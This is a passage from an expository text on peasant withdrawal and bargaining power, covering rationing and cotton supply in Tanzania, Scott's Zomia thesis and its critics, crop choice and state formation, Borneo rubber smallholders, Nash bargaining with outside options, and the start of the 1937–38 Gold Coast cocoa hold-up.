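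The squeeze is also another possible explanation for why some peasants seem not to care about prices. Families with fixed needs may sell more when the price falls and less when it rises. An official who expects higher prices to bring in more cotton will think these families irrational, although they are carefully tracking what they need to buy.

### When the shops were empty

The squeeze depends on shops having goods for those who can pay. In Tanzania in the late 1970s and early 1980s, shops often lacked them. The state had extended its control over crop marketing and retail trade, and rural people had trouble finding basic goods at official prices.

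Bevan, Bigsten and colleagues (1987), in *Peasant supply response in rationed economies*, took up the question of how peasants react to prices in such conditions. The central idea is that farmers earn money in order to spend it. If a household can get only a fixed quantity of goods, it needs only enough cash to pay for that quantity and for its tax. Let T be the tax and other fixed payments, G the quantity of goods it can obtain, g their official price and p the price of its crop. It will then sell

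q = (T + gG) / p

and no more, unless it wants to save. A higher crop price raises the bottom of the fraction and leaves the top unchanged, so sales fall.

At the original prices, the invented cotton family sold 300 kilograms to raise 3,000 shillings. Now the village shop receives only a third of its usual cloth, salt, soap and paraffin, so the family can spend only 400 shillings on these goods instead of 1,200. It therefore needs 2,200 shillings in all and sells 220 kilograms. The government, worried about falling deliveries, raises the cotton price from 10 shillings a kilogram to 12.50. The family can then raise its 2,200 shillings with 176 kilograms, and deliveries fall by another fifth.

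The higher price might have worked if the shops had been stocked, because the family could have bought more cloth with each extra day's earnings from the cotton field. With the shelves empty, they could only save the money, which is a poor reward for a hard day's work if the shops may stay empty and prices are rising.

Dercon (1993), in *Peasant Supply Response and Macroeconomic Policies*, tested for such effects in the history of Tanzanian cotton. He found a negative aggregate supply response, meaning that total output falls when prices rise. He took this as support for what Bevan and co-authors had concluded in 1989 about rationing and peasant production, though he used a different method, following a single crop over time. Bevan, Collier and Gunning (1990), in *Peasants and Governments*, studied the same problems by comparing the effects of the coffee price boom in two countries with much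 in common.

A fall in sales when the price rises does not by itself prove that shortages were to blame. The squeeze predicts the same response, because families with fixed needs sell less at a higher price whether the shops are full or empty. If goods return while the crop price stays the same, the shortage explanation predicts that people will grow more cotton. The squeeze predicts little change, because families already had all they wanted to buy. Hyden's explanation, that people put their obligations to kin ahead of the market, also predicts little change.

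In the same years, the forced moves into villages also put some Tanzanian farmers a long way from their old fields. Dercon also compared his results with survey evidence and found that cotton yields grew strongly until the end of the 1960s but stagnated from the 1970s. He concluded that the bias against export crops after the Arusha Declaration had harmed technical progress as well as prices. These changes make it harder to say how much of the decline came from farmers choosing to grow less. But the earlier growth in yields counts against the view that farmers had never been interested in growing cotton.

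A retreat from cotton in these conditions suggests that peasants could withdraw to some extent, because they cut back on a crop the government badly wanted and still had food in the field. It also suggests that they wanted to trade, because the lack of anything to buy was a reason for cutting back. A farmer can have both the ability to refuse, which Hyden emphasised, and the need for goods, which his critics emphasised. The practical conclusion is less favourable to Hyden, because if peasants stop growing cotton because there is no cloth to buy, a government that wants cotton would do better to get cloth into the village shop than to look for ways of capturing them.

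Some of what looked like a return to subsistence was probably trade by other routes. Williams writes that when returns were inadequate, African peasants switched to other crops or bought and sold on black markets. He says the Tanzanian state could not make them produce "for sale to legal markets for meagre returns". A farmer who sells his maize to a private trader disappears from the official buyer's records, although he depends on the market as much as before.

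Williams describes a similar case in Nigeria. State marketing boards had a monopoly of export crops and used it to tax growers very heavily. Agricultural exports fell sharply after the civil war, when oil exports took off. But after the Sahel drought of 1972–74, northern farmers grew more grain for Nigerian towns and villages, because demand was rising and the government had never taken control of the internal food market. These farmers could leave the export trade without returning to subsistence. In 1986 the government abolished the boards, devalued the currency and banned many food imports. Crop prices rose, and cocoa and cotton revived somewhat, but because these changes came together, the revival cannot be credited to the end of the boards alone.

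According to Williams, smallholders want a government to give them secure land, roads, tools and fertiliser of their own choosing, and the freedom to sell where prices are best. They often want schools too, but they do not want officials to tell them what to grow. These wishes make more sense for people who want to trade but object to the state's terms than for people who prefer to stay outside the market.

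### Who within a village could withdraw

Much of this argument treats the village, or at least the household, as a unit. Mamdani complained that Hyden's book did not divide peasants into classes, and that its description fitted only the middle peasants, who had enough land and tools to work for themselves. He had found in his own village study in Lango that poorer families left land idle because they lacked hoes. Williams describes a widow who owns a field but cannot plough it, so she rents it out or lets someone else farm it for a share of the crop. Although she has secure land, which is Hyden's main condition, she cannot live from it without another person's labour.

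The most careful early evidence on differences of this kind in Tanzania comes from a 1980 survey by the International Labour Office and the University of Dar es Salaam, which covered a random sample of 600 households in 20 villages across 8 regions. Using this survey, Collier, Radwan and Wangwe (1986), in *Labour and poverty in rural Tanzania*, found inequality both between and within villages after more than a decade of official efforts to make rural society equal.

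Surveys of this type often report the share of a household's income that is subsistence, meaning the value of the food it grows and eats divided by its total income. This share doesn't measure independence, because a family short of food can have a higher share than one with a surplus. For example, one family might harvest ten sacks of maize, eat nine and sell one, though it needs twelve to eat properly. A richer neighbour might harvest forty, eat sixteen and sell twenty-four. If maize is their only income, subsistence makes up 90 percent of the first family's income and 40 percent of the second's. Yet the richer family could stop selling for a year and still have full stores, while the poorer one sells a sack it cannot spare, runs out before the next harvest and looks for work.

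Official statistics may also understate how many villagers work for wages. Tanzania's president had described subsistence agriculture as the normal condition of the countryside, and the official labour force survey suggested that only 11 percent of rural households contained a wage worker. In *The Poverty of the Smallholder Ideal*, Mueller (2012) questioned policymakers' usual assumption that the great majority of rural Africans were self-employed smallholders, and thought rural wage labour was more important than this picture suggested.

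If he is right, some of the rural people whom statisticians counted as independent farmers were living partly on wages from other farmers. Even if they could avoid a cotton officer, they could not easily avoid the neighbour who hired them to weed, particularly in the months before the harvest, when they had eaten their own stores. Working for the neighbour then could also mean neglecting their own field when it most needed weeding, and starting the next year short of food again.

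Within the household, the option to withdraw belonged mainly to whoever controlled the land and the money from crops, and Staudt had shown that this was often the husband. A man could decide to give up cotton and tell his wife to plant more maize, but she would do much of the work either way. If she wanted to stop working in his cotton field, she had to bargain with him.

Age also mattered, and young people could sometimes find a way out through the market when the land did not offer one. Among Yoruba and Hausa farmers in Nigeria, according to Williams, men managed crop production and drew on the labour of their sons and wives. When economic opportunities appeared outside the household, sons could contest their fathers' demands and obtain better terms. A son's exit option was to earn a wage or trade on his own account, and he could threaten to leave subsistence farming to do so. If he left,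 the household would lose his labour and become less self-sufficient.

### Growing staples and buying food

Rural families in Tanzania have mostly tried to grow their own staple food, and many manage it in a reasonable year. The family in the earlier example harvests twenty sacks of maize, keeps fifteen for food and seed, and sells five. If drought reduces the harvest to sixteen sacks and the family still keeps fifteen, it has one left to sell, so a 20 percent fall in the harvest reduces its sales by 80 percent. Because millions of farms behave in roughly this way, the amount of grain reaching the towns swings much more than the harvest does.

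A family that protects its own food supply in this way can feed itself in ordinary years, but not in a severe drought. Williams records that Tanganyika's food production under colonial rule was vulnerable to drought, and that the country needed imports and famine relief in poor years. A household that needs famine relief one year in eight is self-sufficient in the other seven, but it cannot break off relations with whoever controls the relief, because it doesn't know which year will be bad.

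More recent surveys suggest that poorer smallholders have little margin even without a general drought. REPOA (2020), a Tanzanian research institute, divided smallholder households into five groups by wealth. Households in the richest group were seven times more likely than those in the poorest to eat three or more meals a day, and the gap in how often they ate meat was about as large. These figures don't measure how much of the food came from the family's own field, but they suggest that many of the poorest families could not sell less without first finding a way to eat more.

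Peasants who cannot grow enough food have to earn money to buy the rest. *Income diversification and household welfare in Tanzania 2008–13* (2023) compares farming with several other sources of labour income. Households that added other kinds of work to their farming were generally better off, and wage jobs outside agriculture clearly helped both men and women. Wage work on other people's farms accounted for much of the growth in employment among women from poorer rural households, but household consumption did not rise with it. The study concludes that these women apparently took such work because nothing else was available.

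## Flight and partial withdrawal in Southeast Asia

In the African cases, most peasants stayed where they were and withheld crops or effort, but peasants in precolonial Southeast Asia could often also leave. Land was plentiful and people were scarce, so a family that left one lord could usually find another who wanted them. Historians generally agree that lowland peasants moved between lords in this way, but disagree about whether large numbers also fled to the hills and organised their lives there to keep states out.

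### Changing patrons in the lowlands

In *From Avoidance to Confrontation*, Adas (1981) used "avoidance protest" to mean flight, withdrawal into religious sects and other ways discontented people try to lighten their burdens without confronting those they blame. Historians had mostly studied riots and rebellions, but Adas thought avoidance had been more common in many societies, perhaps in most preindustrial ones. Slaves ran away from American plantations, medieval serfs moved to towns, and Russian peasants left for the frontier.

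His main cases were Burma and Java. A peasant there who wanted to escape a demanding lord could attach himself to another patron, move to another village or clear land in the forest. Some people found shelter on monastic land or in villages that the ruler had exempted from tax, and others joined bandits. Javanese villagers could also sit in the square before the ruler's palace until he heard their complaint, which Hirschman would call voice.

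Kings in both countries claimed enormous power but governed through local lords and headmen, who kept part of what they collected and competed with one another for followers. Suppose a lord takes ten baskets of rice a year from each of 100 households. If he raises the charge to twelve and 17 households leave, he collects 996 baskets instead of 1,000. He also loses the labour and soldiers those households supplied, possibly to a rival.

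Hirschman found little evidence that chiefs improved when people left them for a rival. Competition among lords in Burma and Java makes such improvement more plausible, because each household that left one patron could strengthen another. But the threat of leaving gave peasants only limited protection, since a family that moved lost its house and standing crops, and could gain nothing if every lord within reach demanded as much.

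Rulers who were short of people could also use force. According to Delalande (2013), in *Zomia, Land Without State*, states in the region raided for slaves, and the Burmese and Thai states systematically tattooed their taxpayers. Nieboer and Domar expected such coercion where land is plentiful. Avoidance also continued for a time under colonial rule. In the late 1840s large numbers of peasants fled villages in Demak and Grobogan, in north-eastern Java, where the Dutch had introduced forced tobacco growing in the previous decade.

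### Scott's stateless hills

James Scott (2009) took the idea of avoidance much further in *The Art of Not Being Governed*, arguing that for two thousand years people had been moving into the uplands of Southeast Asia to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and war. He called the region Zomia, a name the Dutch social scientist Willem van Schendel had coined in 2002 from a local term for hill people. Scott's definition, quoted in a review in Connections, includes nearly all the land above about 300 metres from Vietnam's Central Highlands to north-eastern India, an area of 2.5 million square kilometres with about 100 million inhabitants.

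Scott thought that many hill people were descended from people who had left states, and that they had chosen to go on living without one. Lowland histories usually portrayed hill peoples as survivors from an earlier stage of society, whom civilisation had not yet reached.

The first part of his explanation is what he called the "friction of terrain". A ruler's reach depended on travel time rather than distance. As Delalande explains, a hill a few kilometres from the capital could be freer than a valley several hundred kilometres away on a navigable river. Soldiers who climb for days to collect rice also eat much of it on the journey.

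Scott also thought that hill people farmed in ways that frustrated officials. In shifting cultivation, a family clears and burns a patch of forest, plants it for one or a few seasons, then moves to another, so an official's list of fields is soon out of date. Some families grew roots such as cassava and sweet potato, which mature quickly, take little work and stay hidden in the ground.

In Scott's view, hill culture also helped keep the state away. Small, scattered groups without permanent chiefs gave a ruler nobody to negotiate with. People who kept their histories and genealogies by word of mouth could revise them when they needed new allies. Scott even suggested that some groups had deliberately given up writing.

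Scott wrote that his argument no longer held after about the middle of the twentieth century, because states had acquired roads and other technologies that overcame the terrain. Sadan (2010), a historian of northern Burma, asked in her review why he excluded only this period, when colonial states had already differed greatly from the early kingdoms. She objected that Scott left "the state" largely undefined and treated it as if it had behaved in much the same way for centuries.

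In Scott's account, fugitives benefited by escaping the state, and his thesis does not require that kings treated the subjects who stayed any better. Lowland rulers clearly minded losing subjects, since they registered and tattooed them and taught them that life outside the state was barbarous. But these were ways to keep subjects without offering them better terms.

### Crops that are hard to tax

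Valley paddy rice grows in permanent fields and ripens at about the same time every year, so a collector who comes at harvest can see the crop, take his share and store it for months. Cassava is much less attractive to a collector because farmers can leave it in the ground and dig it up as they need it, and it rots soon after harvest. It is also heavy to carry because the roots are about 70 percent water. A 100-kilogram load contains only about 30 kilograms of solid food, while the same weight of dry grain contains more than 80.

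*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) tests whether this difference helps explain where states arose. It argues that a ruler does not need to wait for a surplus, because he can seize stored grain from farmers who depend on it even when they have none to spare. Some of the population then dies or is not replaced. The remaining farmers each have more land and produce more, and the ruler takes the extra output. The usual theory is instead that farming first produced a surplus, which then supported rulers and soldiers.

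In one model, a farmer chooses between cereals, which rulers can tax and bandits can steal, and tubers, which neither can take. If a field yields 100 units of food in cereals or 80 in tubers, the farmer will accept a tax of up to 20 units on his grain, since above that he does better with tubers. If tubers would yield 95, he will accept at most 5, which may be too little to support a state. The option to grow tubers sets a minimum on what he keeps, even in years when he plants only grain.

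In the model, farmers also have a reason to accept a ruler. Even a selfish ruler leaves them better off than bandits would, because he keeps to a fixed tax and drives the bandits away. This fits poorly with Scott's view, as Delalande describes it, that the state is always harmful.

For their first test, Mayshar and colleagues used records of 1,248 pre-industrial societies, most observed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The records rank political organisation on five levels, from communities with no authority above them to large states. Simply comparing societies' crops with their political organisation could mislead, since a state may make its subjects grow grain. The economists therefore estimated from climate data how many more calories the best local cereal would yield than the best local root, and used only the part of each society's crop choice that this difference predicted.

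On that estimate, relying mainly on cereals raised a society by more than one level, roughly from a tribe to a small chiefdom. Land productivity had no significant effect once the economists controlled for the crop. Societies that relied mainly on cereals also had heavier taxes, by about one point on a scale from zero to two, but only 56 societies had usable tax records, and they advised caution about this result.

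Another test used the movement of crops across the Atlantic after 1500, which changed the advantage of cereals over roots by different amounts in different places. The economists followed the territories of 151 present-day countries between 1000 and 1950. An increase of one standard deviation in the advantage of cereals was associated with a rise of 0.19 in political hierarchy, measured on an index from zero to one. The effect shrank by about a third when they left out periods of colonial rule.

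They also divided a map of the Old World into one-degree squares and looked at where ancient cities stood. In squares with wild relatives of cereals but not of root crops, the chance of finding a city founded before AD 400 was 21 percent, compared with 1.3 percent in all other squares.

Since these tests use different kinds of evidence, they make a good case that grain helped states form, but they are less informative about why. Grain may have favoured states because rulers could seize it, but storing it may also have required leaders, and its durability may have encouraged trade that needed protection. Mayshar and colleagues accept that their statistics cannot separate these explanations.

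The tests bear on Scott's claim that states need crops they can tax, but they do not test his claim that hill people chose their crops to avoid tax. In the main test, the economists used climate data to exclude the effects of politics on crops, including any planting of root crops to escape a ruler.

Some cases come closer to a deliberate choice. Women in Malawi, especially single women, often prefer bitter, poisonous varieties of cassava, even though they take much more work to make edible, because thieves prefer the other kinds. In seventeenth-century Congo, a leader of the Bushong people promoted maize and built a kingdom, while the neighbouring Lele avoided cereals and stayed outside it. The Lele may have been protecting their independence, although the ambitious Bushong leader seems to have come before the grain.

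Dates and geography both complicate Scott's account. Cassava and sweet potato came from the Americas, so people who fled to the hills before the sixteenth century must have lived on something else, such as yams or hill rice. High ground also does not always keep states away. Mayshar and colleagues point out that the Incas ruled a powerful state from the mountains, while no major state arose in the Amazon lowlands.

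### How many people fled to the hills?

In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?*, Victor Lieberman (2010), a historian of Burma, examined Scott's evidence for flight and found too little to support the argument. He agreed with much of Scott's book. According to a summary on the blog Understanding Society, he accepted that hill peoples had shaped their own societies and that relations with the lowlands had influenced them throughout. But except perhaps in central Vietnam, he saw only "a rather limited record of displacement and flight".

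Many of Thailand's best-known hill peoples, including the Hmong, Lahu, Akha, Mien and Lisu, came from China. The earliest specific movement into the Southeast Asian hills that Lieberman found in Scott's book was of Lahu who went south into Burma after a failed revolt in 1807. He cited the anthropologist Jean Michaud, who dates the substantial migrations from southern China into the peninsula to the 1860s through the 1890s. If Michaud is right, many of these groups had lived in their present hills for less than a century by the end of the period Scott covers.

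Lieberman also examined Scott's examples of people escaping the Burmese and Thai kingdoms. Several concerned people leaving China, or moving from one part of the hills to another. Others came from sources with no mention of hills. Lieberman knew of two early accounts of people in Pegu, in southern Burma, who escaped into the wilds, but it is unclear from either whether they went uphill or into lowland jungle.

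Lieberman complained that Scott had used no Burmese-language material and had cited four royal orders from a translated collection of more than 10,000. Lieberman considered Burmese official records fairly reliable and had used them in earlier work to trace people who moved without permission. Officials who tracked runaways that carefully would probably have noticed a mass movement into the hills.

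Scott had anticipated part of this criticism. He wrote in the book that most hill people had been evading the Chinese state in particular, and that the record was "somewhat speculative until 1500" but clear enough afterwards. He pointed to Ming and Qing campaigns against hill peoples, and to the mid-nineteenth-century uprisings in south-western China that left millions looking for refuge. He also saw ample evidence of flight from Burmese and Thai slave raiders. The two men therefore agree more about China than about the Southeast Asian kingdoms, and more about recent centuries than about earlier ones.

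In Scott's defense, people who slipped away from a government would rarely have left a record of their departure, and many hill legends describe an escape. But these legends are hard to use as evidence. Lieberman cites the anthropologist F. K. Lehman, who studied the Chin of western Burma and suspected that twentieth-century ties with the plains had encouraged people to invent histories of earlier contact. More people may have fled than Lieberman found, but missing records cannot establish that they did.

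Lieberman's comparison with Borneo is harder for Scott to answer. People in the interior of Borneo practised shifting cultivation and spoke many local languages, much like the peoples of Zomia, but no strong lowland state had driven them there. Lieberman also pointed to New Guinea, where outside trade and slaving hardly touched the interior. Shifting cultivation can be a sensible way to farm where forest is plentiful and labour is short. Many of the customs that Scott attributed to flight could therefore have developed without it.

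This comparison does not rule out that people in Burma or Thailand valued the same customs because they made it easier to avoid officials. A family may move its fields for the sake of the soil and also be glad that the tax collector cannot find them. But Scott argued that people adopted or kept these customs largely because of the state, and the evidence that this was their reason is weak.

Lieberman also doubted that lowland rulers depended on manpower as heavily as Scott supposed. Scott allowed that sea trade could make up for a lack of people, but thought that farming states usually defeated trading ones. Lieberman pointed to the succession of thinly populated maritime powers around the Strait of Malacca. A king whose income came mainly from customs duties would lose less when farmers fled, so the dispute concerns both how much flight there was and how much it could have restrained rulers.

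According to Delalande, the Marxist scholar Tom Brass attacked the book in 2012, accusing Scott of playing into the hands of conservative neoliberalism, which favours markets and a smaller state. The accusation has no bearing on whether people fled to the hills in 1600. But the worry is reasonable for anyone who wants a government to protect poor people from landlords and employers, since a general suspicion of states could weaken that protection.

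### Hill trade, slaving and hill rulers

The peoples of Zomia traded valuable forest products to the valleys for lowland goods, and Scott never claimed that they lived without trade. People also moved in both directions, and some hill families settled in the valleys when conditions there improved. Although the hill peoples had left the valley rulers' reach, they were not self-sufficient by the standard used for African households.

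This trade included people. According to the Connections review, lowland states raided the hills for slaves, while hill people raided one another and the valleys and sold captives to lowland buyers. Lieberman adds that many hill captors kept their slaves instead of selling them. Captives held beyond a king's reach were no freer than they would have been under his rule, and slaving profits tied the raiders to the lowland market.

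Political authority also existed in the hills. Tai princes ruled small wet-rice states in upland valleys well above Scott's line of 300 metres, and many Kachin communities in northern Burma had chiefs. Scott emphasized the *gumlao*, Kachin communities that had rejected their chiefs, which he knew from the work of the anthropologist Edmund Leach. Sadan answered that even without a chief, kinship still ranked people and governed their dealings with one another. She linked the *gumlao* of the nineteenth-century sources to an especially violent period, when the British were advancing from one side and rebellions were spreading in China on the other. Kachin groups were trying to secure a good position among several states as much as to resist any of them.

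Sadan's other evidence also counts against Scott's theory. In the 1820s the Singpho, close relatives of the Kachin, had settled in lowland Assam, where they kept up the ancestor worship that scholars associate with shifting cultivation. Some of their chiefs could read and write Assamese or Burmese and used this skill in dealing with neighbouring rulers. Sadan spent years studying the everyday and ritual forms of Jinghpaw, the main Kachin language, and found no sign that its speakers had once had writing and abandoned it. The British later recruited soldiers most eagerly from the peoples of the highest Kachin mountains, who should have been the hardest to reach according to Scott's theory.

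Scott called Sadan's review fair commentary and critique but did not answer it point by point. Sadan objected to making flight the main explanation of upland society, though she did not deny that people had fled from the lowlands. The Kachin chiefs she described could deal with more than one state and gain by choosing among them, an option not open to people who cut all ties.

### Rice and rubber in Borneo

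Farmers in Borneo sold rubber on the world market without depending on that market for food. The anthropologist Michael Dove studied this arrangement, particularly among the Kantu' of West Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo. Each year a family cleared a patch of forest and grew rice there to eat. It planted rubber trees on some of its old rice land and tapped them when it wanted money for goods it could not make.

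Rice and rubber fitted together well because rice needs a great deal of work at certain times of year, and a family can tap rubber in between. A mature rubber tree also stays useful if nobody taps it for a season, so the family could stop tapping when prices were poor, losing only the income, and start again when it needed cash. Dove thought this freedom from outside pressure had helped the smallholders compete with the large estates, which had to pay workers and managers whatever the price of rubber.

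The rice in this system was a cereal, the kind of crop that Mayshar and colleagues associate with states, but it was hard for a distant government to tax because it grew in scattered fields that moved every year. The rubber was much easier to tax because it had to leave through a port. A customs officer on the coast could collect from the exporter without anyone visiting the farms. The exporter then paid the trader less, and the trader paid less to the family upriver.

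The Dutch colonial government used this advantage in the 1930s. Rubber prices had collapsed in the Depression, and in 1934 the governments of the main producing territories agreed to limit exports. In the Dutch East Indies, officials could give each estate a quota, but they had no register of the many smallholders. They instead placed a special duty on smallholder rubber, expecting that growers who received less for it would tap less.

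Smallholder exports were hard to limit, and the government raised the duty repeatedly. One possible reason for this difficulty is the squeeze that Bernstein described, since families with fixed needs had to tap more when the duty lowered the price they received. They would give up the extra tapping, and do without some of the goods they usually bought, only if the price fell too low to make it worth the trouble. By 1937 the government was replacing the duty with individual licences, which required it to find the growers and count their trees.

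The duty cost these families a good deal of money, but it could not deprive them of the rice they grew to eat. Their position depended on continuing to grow rice. In the same decade, a story spread through the interior of Borneo that the rubber was eating the rice, and Dove interpreted it as a warning against giving too much land and labour to the market.

Smallholders had secure food supplies, so they could have stopped tapping more easily than the estates could have stopped paying their costs. But this gave them no bargaining power over the government, because the duty was meant to reduce the amount of rubber they sold, and a collective refusal to tap would have done the same.

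## When an exit option gives bargaining power

The Borneo smallholders lacked bargaining power because the government wanted less of their rubber. Economists have a simple way to combine what each side in a bargain stands to lose.

### Dividing a hundred sacks

Suppose a farmer can grow 100 sacks of grain a year if a ruler maintains a canal that waters the farmer's land. If they fail to agree, the farmer can grow 60 sacks without the canal and the ruler gets nothing. These amounts are their fallbacks, so an agreement adds 40 sacks. In 1950, the American mathematician John Nash proposed a solution under which two bargainers in this position split the gain evenly. The farmer then gets 80 sacks and the ruler 20.

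Now suppose the ruler could send his canal workers to a silver mine instead, which would bring him the equivalent of 30 sacks. The two fallbacks come to 90 sacks, so an agreement adds only 10. The farmer gets 65 and the ruler 35. The farmer gets 15 sacks fewer than before, although his land is just as good. If the mine brought in 40 sacks, the fallbacks would add up to the full 100 and there would be nothing left to bargain over.

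In general, if the farmer's fallback is F and the ruler's is R, the farmer gets

F + (100 − F − R) / 2 = 50 + (F − R) / 2

The farmer gains half a sack in the bargain for each extra sack in his own fallback, and loses half a sack for each extra sack in the ruler's fallback. The economist Eric Rasmusen explains intuitively why the two would split the gain from a deal evenly: whoever has the larger share loses more if the talks fail, and so has less reason to be stubborn. Hyden's account of the uncaptured peasant is almost entirely about the farmer's fallback.

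The mine affects the bargain only because the ruler has to choose between it and the canal. If he could have both, he would collect his 30 sacks whether or not the farmer agreed to a deal, and they would still divide the harvest 80 to 20. Income that doesn't depend on a deal, such as oil revenue, may still strengthen a ruler by letting him wait longer for the farmer to give in. The calculation also treats the farmer's 60 sacks as fixed, but a ruler who can burn the field can reduce them.

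### Eating at home and running away

The farmer could get his 60 sacks in two different ways. He might stay at home and live on his own grain while he bargains. Or he might have nothing to live on while he bargains, but be able to move to another district for good and make a living there worth 60 sacks a year.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed why this difference matters. They connected Nash's formula to haggling, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer. In the first of their two models, people settle because they would rather have their share sooner. In the second, they settle because each refusal risks ending the talks. Both models lead to Nash's solution when the pressure to settle becomes very small, but the fallback in the formula differs. It is what people live on during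 the dispute in the first model, and what they would have after the talks collapsed in the second.

If the offer gives the farmer 80 sacks and the ruler 20, and the farmer can eat his own grain while they argue, a year's delay leaves him with 60 sacks instead of 80. He and the ruler each lose 20, so they are under equal pressure to settle. If the farmer has nothing to eat during the delay, he loses 80 sacks while the ruler still loses only 20. The farmer will then have to give ground, and their losses from waiting are equal only when they split the harvest 50 to 50.

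If this hungry farmer can get 60 sacks in another district, he won't accept 50 from the ruler, so the ruler has to offer him 60. The ruler has no reason to offer more, because the farmer can't do better by leaving. If the other district would give him only 40, he is better off staying for 50, and threatening to leave won't get him more.

| The farmer's position | Farmer gets | Ruler gets |
|---|---|---|
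| Lives on 60 sacks at home during the dispute | 80 | 20 |
| Has nothing during the dispute, but 60 if he leaves for good | 60 | 40 |
| Has nothing during the dispute, and only 40 if he leaves for good | 50 | 50 |

In this model, being able to run away limits how bad the farmer's terms can get, and having food during the dispute gives him leverage to improve them. A refuge in Scott's hills would therefore have protected lowland peasants from the very worst terms but gained them little more. If a dispute may turn violent even when neither side wants it to, however, the ruler risks losing the farmer by accident. A good place to flee to then improves the farmer's terms, even if he would never choose to go.

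Most real households are somewhere in between. A family with eight months' grain can bargain comfortably for perhaps six months, and a ruler who knows how much grain it has can wait until the seventh, when the family is under more pressure to settle.

### Whether people bargain this way

Before this work, economists had often used whatever people could get elsewhere as the fallback in Nash's formula. By that method, the farmer who can flee would get 80 sacks rather than 60. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two methods with how people actually bargained, and reported that the newer prediction did well against the conventional one. The newer prediction is that an outside option affects the deal only if the person who has it would otherwise leave.

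Later results fit the theory less well. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that the bargaining would end by itself, and who moved first, all together. The data largely refuted the theory's predictions, and the players often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two situations, behaviour also tended to differ more. The theory seems better at predicting who will gain from a change than how much they will gain.

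Bargaining power also depends on who can leave. If only the person who receives an offer can leave, he can also threaten to prolong the bargaining. If the person who made the offer can leave as soon as it is refused, that threat is not credible, and the first to make an offer should do much better. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, found this pattern in an experiment, once he allowed for subjects who disliked unequal shares. A farmer with a full granary can wait for a better price, but this will not help him much against a trader who names a price and drives on to the next village if the farmer refuses.

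No participant in these experiments went hungry when the talks failed or had to go on living near a person he had defied, so the exact shares in the table are only illustrations. The experiments do support the distinction between having a floor and having leverage.

### When a government gives way

In Nash's formula, each side's share can vary by degrees. Clark and colleagues used Hirschman's ideas to build a narrower model of whether a government will reverse something it has done to its citizens.

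Suppose a government takes an extra 10 sacks from a household. The household can put up with the loss, withdraw or complain. The time and risk of complaining are equivalent to losing 2 sacks. If the household complains, the government either returns the 10 sacks or ignores the complaint. If the government ignores it, the household either withdraws or puts up with the loss.

The household's threat to withdraw is believable only if withdrawing is better for it than accepting the loss. The government compares the 10 sacks with the value of the household's continued cooperation, through future deliveries, labour or political support. If that cooperation is worth 15 sacks, the government will return the 10 to keep it. If it is worth only 6, the government will keep the 10 and let the household withdraw. Clark and colleagues call the first government dependent and the second autonomous.

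So the household gets its grain back only when it can withdraw and the government depends on it. If the government is autonomous, a household that can withdraw leaves. The government keeps the grain of a household that cannot withdraw, however much it needs that household.

A very good exit option can also prevent negotiation. If withdrawing would leave the household 9 sacks better off than accepting the loss, it will not complain, because winning would leave it only 8 sacks better off after the cost of complaining. It will withdraw even though the government would have returned the grain.

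The government also has to care about the future. In a tax version of the model, a higher rate brings in more revenue this year, but afterwards the taxpayers withdraw and pay nothing. If the government can take either 40 sacks once or 20 sacks every year, it will keep to 20 only if a sack next year is worth at least half as much to it as a sack today, so a ruler who expects a coup before the next harvest will take the 40.

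Clark and colleagues then let the government decide at the start whether to take the grain. A government that depends on people who can withdraw leaves them alone, so those with the most power may never have to protest. This makes sense, but it makes the theory hard to check against history. Low taxes and no protests could mean that the peasants were powerful, that they were content, or that the ruler lacked the officials to collect more.

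Uncertainty tends to help the peasants. A government that cannot tell who has stored grain may make concessions to some people who could not have held out for a month, so poor families have good reason to keep their granaries private. The government gains nothing when peasants are unsure whether it needs them, because they are then more likely to leave without asking for better terms.

This argument treats the people who might withdraw as a single actor. Clark and colleagues deliberately leave aside the problem of organising them, which is very large for peasants. No state will change its cotton policy over one family's acre. And if everyone else in the district holds back cotton until the price rises, that family does best by selling now and then selling again at the higher price.

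### When leaving weakens protest

Hirschman worried that exit could weaken voice. He started thinking about this because of the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though lorries competed with them for the groundnut trade. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The managers did not suffer much from the lost business, because the government covered their deficits.

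In terms of the later model, the customers could withdraw, but the railway did not depend on their money, so it had little reason to improve. Clark and colleagues nevertheless think Hirschman had the main relationship backwards, since in their model complaints work only because the person complaining might leave. Hirschman himself later accepted that an important customer's threat to leave can strengthen a complaint. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes the threat of leaving from actually leaving, because the threat gives others a reason to listen, while leaving removes the person who would press the complaint.

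*Taking Voice Seriously* argues that citizens have power when exit is easy and can also have it when exit is hard, and that the real problem arises when exit is moderately hard. People who know they are stuck with an institution have a strong reason to organise and improve it. Clark and colleagues assume that a government can safely ignore such people, which is doubtful if they can riot, strike or vote it out.

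For peasants, the worry applies mostly to quiet withdrawal. A household can replace its cotton with maize without a meeting, a leader or a list of demands. This makes the withdrawal hard to punish, but officials see only that deliveries have fallen, and they may blame laziness or custom, as many in Tanzania did. The households that can switch most easily are also likely to be those with spare land and labour, whose complaints officials might have taken seriously.

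### The cocoa hold-up of 1937–38

In early November 1937, cocoa farmers in the Gold Coast, the British colony that is now Ghana, stopped selling their crop. They also boycotted certain European goods. The hold-up, as people called it, lasted until 28 April 1938. Unlike the quiet retreat from cotton, the hold-up was open and organised, and the farmers had a specific demand.

They objected to an agreement among the European firms that bought their cocoa. The Commission on the Marketing of West African Cocoa (1938), which the British government sent out under William Nowell, explained how it worked. Thirteen firms shipped about 98 percent of the colony's cocoa, and all but one had signed. Each firm had a fixed share of the total, based on its past trade. A firm that bought more than its share in any month had to hand over the excess to the others, so it had little reason to outbid them. A committee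 in London cabled the maximum price to the coast every day.

The firms said they would still pay the world price less their expenses and a reasonable profit, and that they wanted to end wasteful competition and abuses in buying. African farmers and chiefs suspected a monopoly. The world price had risen sharply during the previous season and then fallen back, which added to their suspicion. On 29 October thousands of farmers met near Accra to protest. The Colonial Secretary, William Ormsby-Gore, replied in the British parliament that the agitation seemed to rest on misapprehensions (Hansard, 1937).

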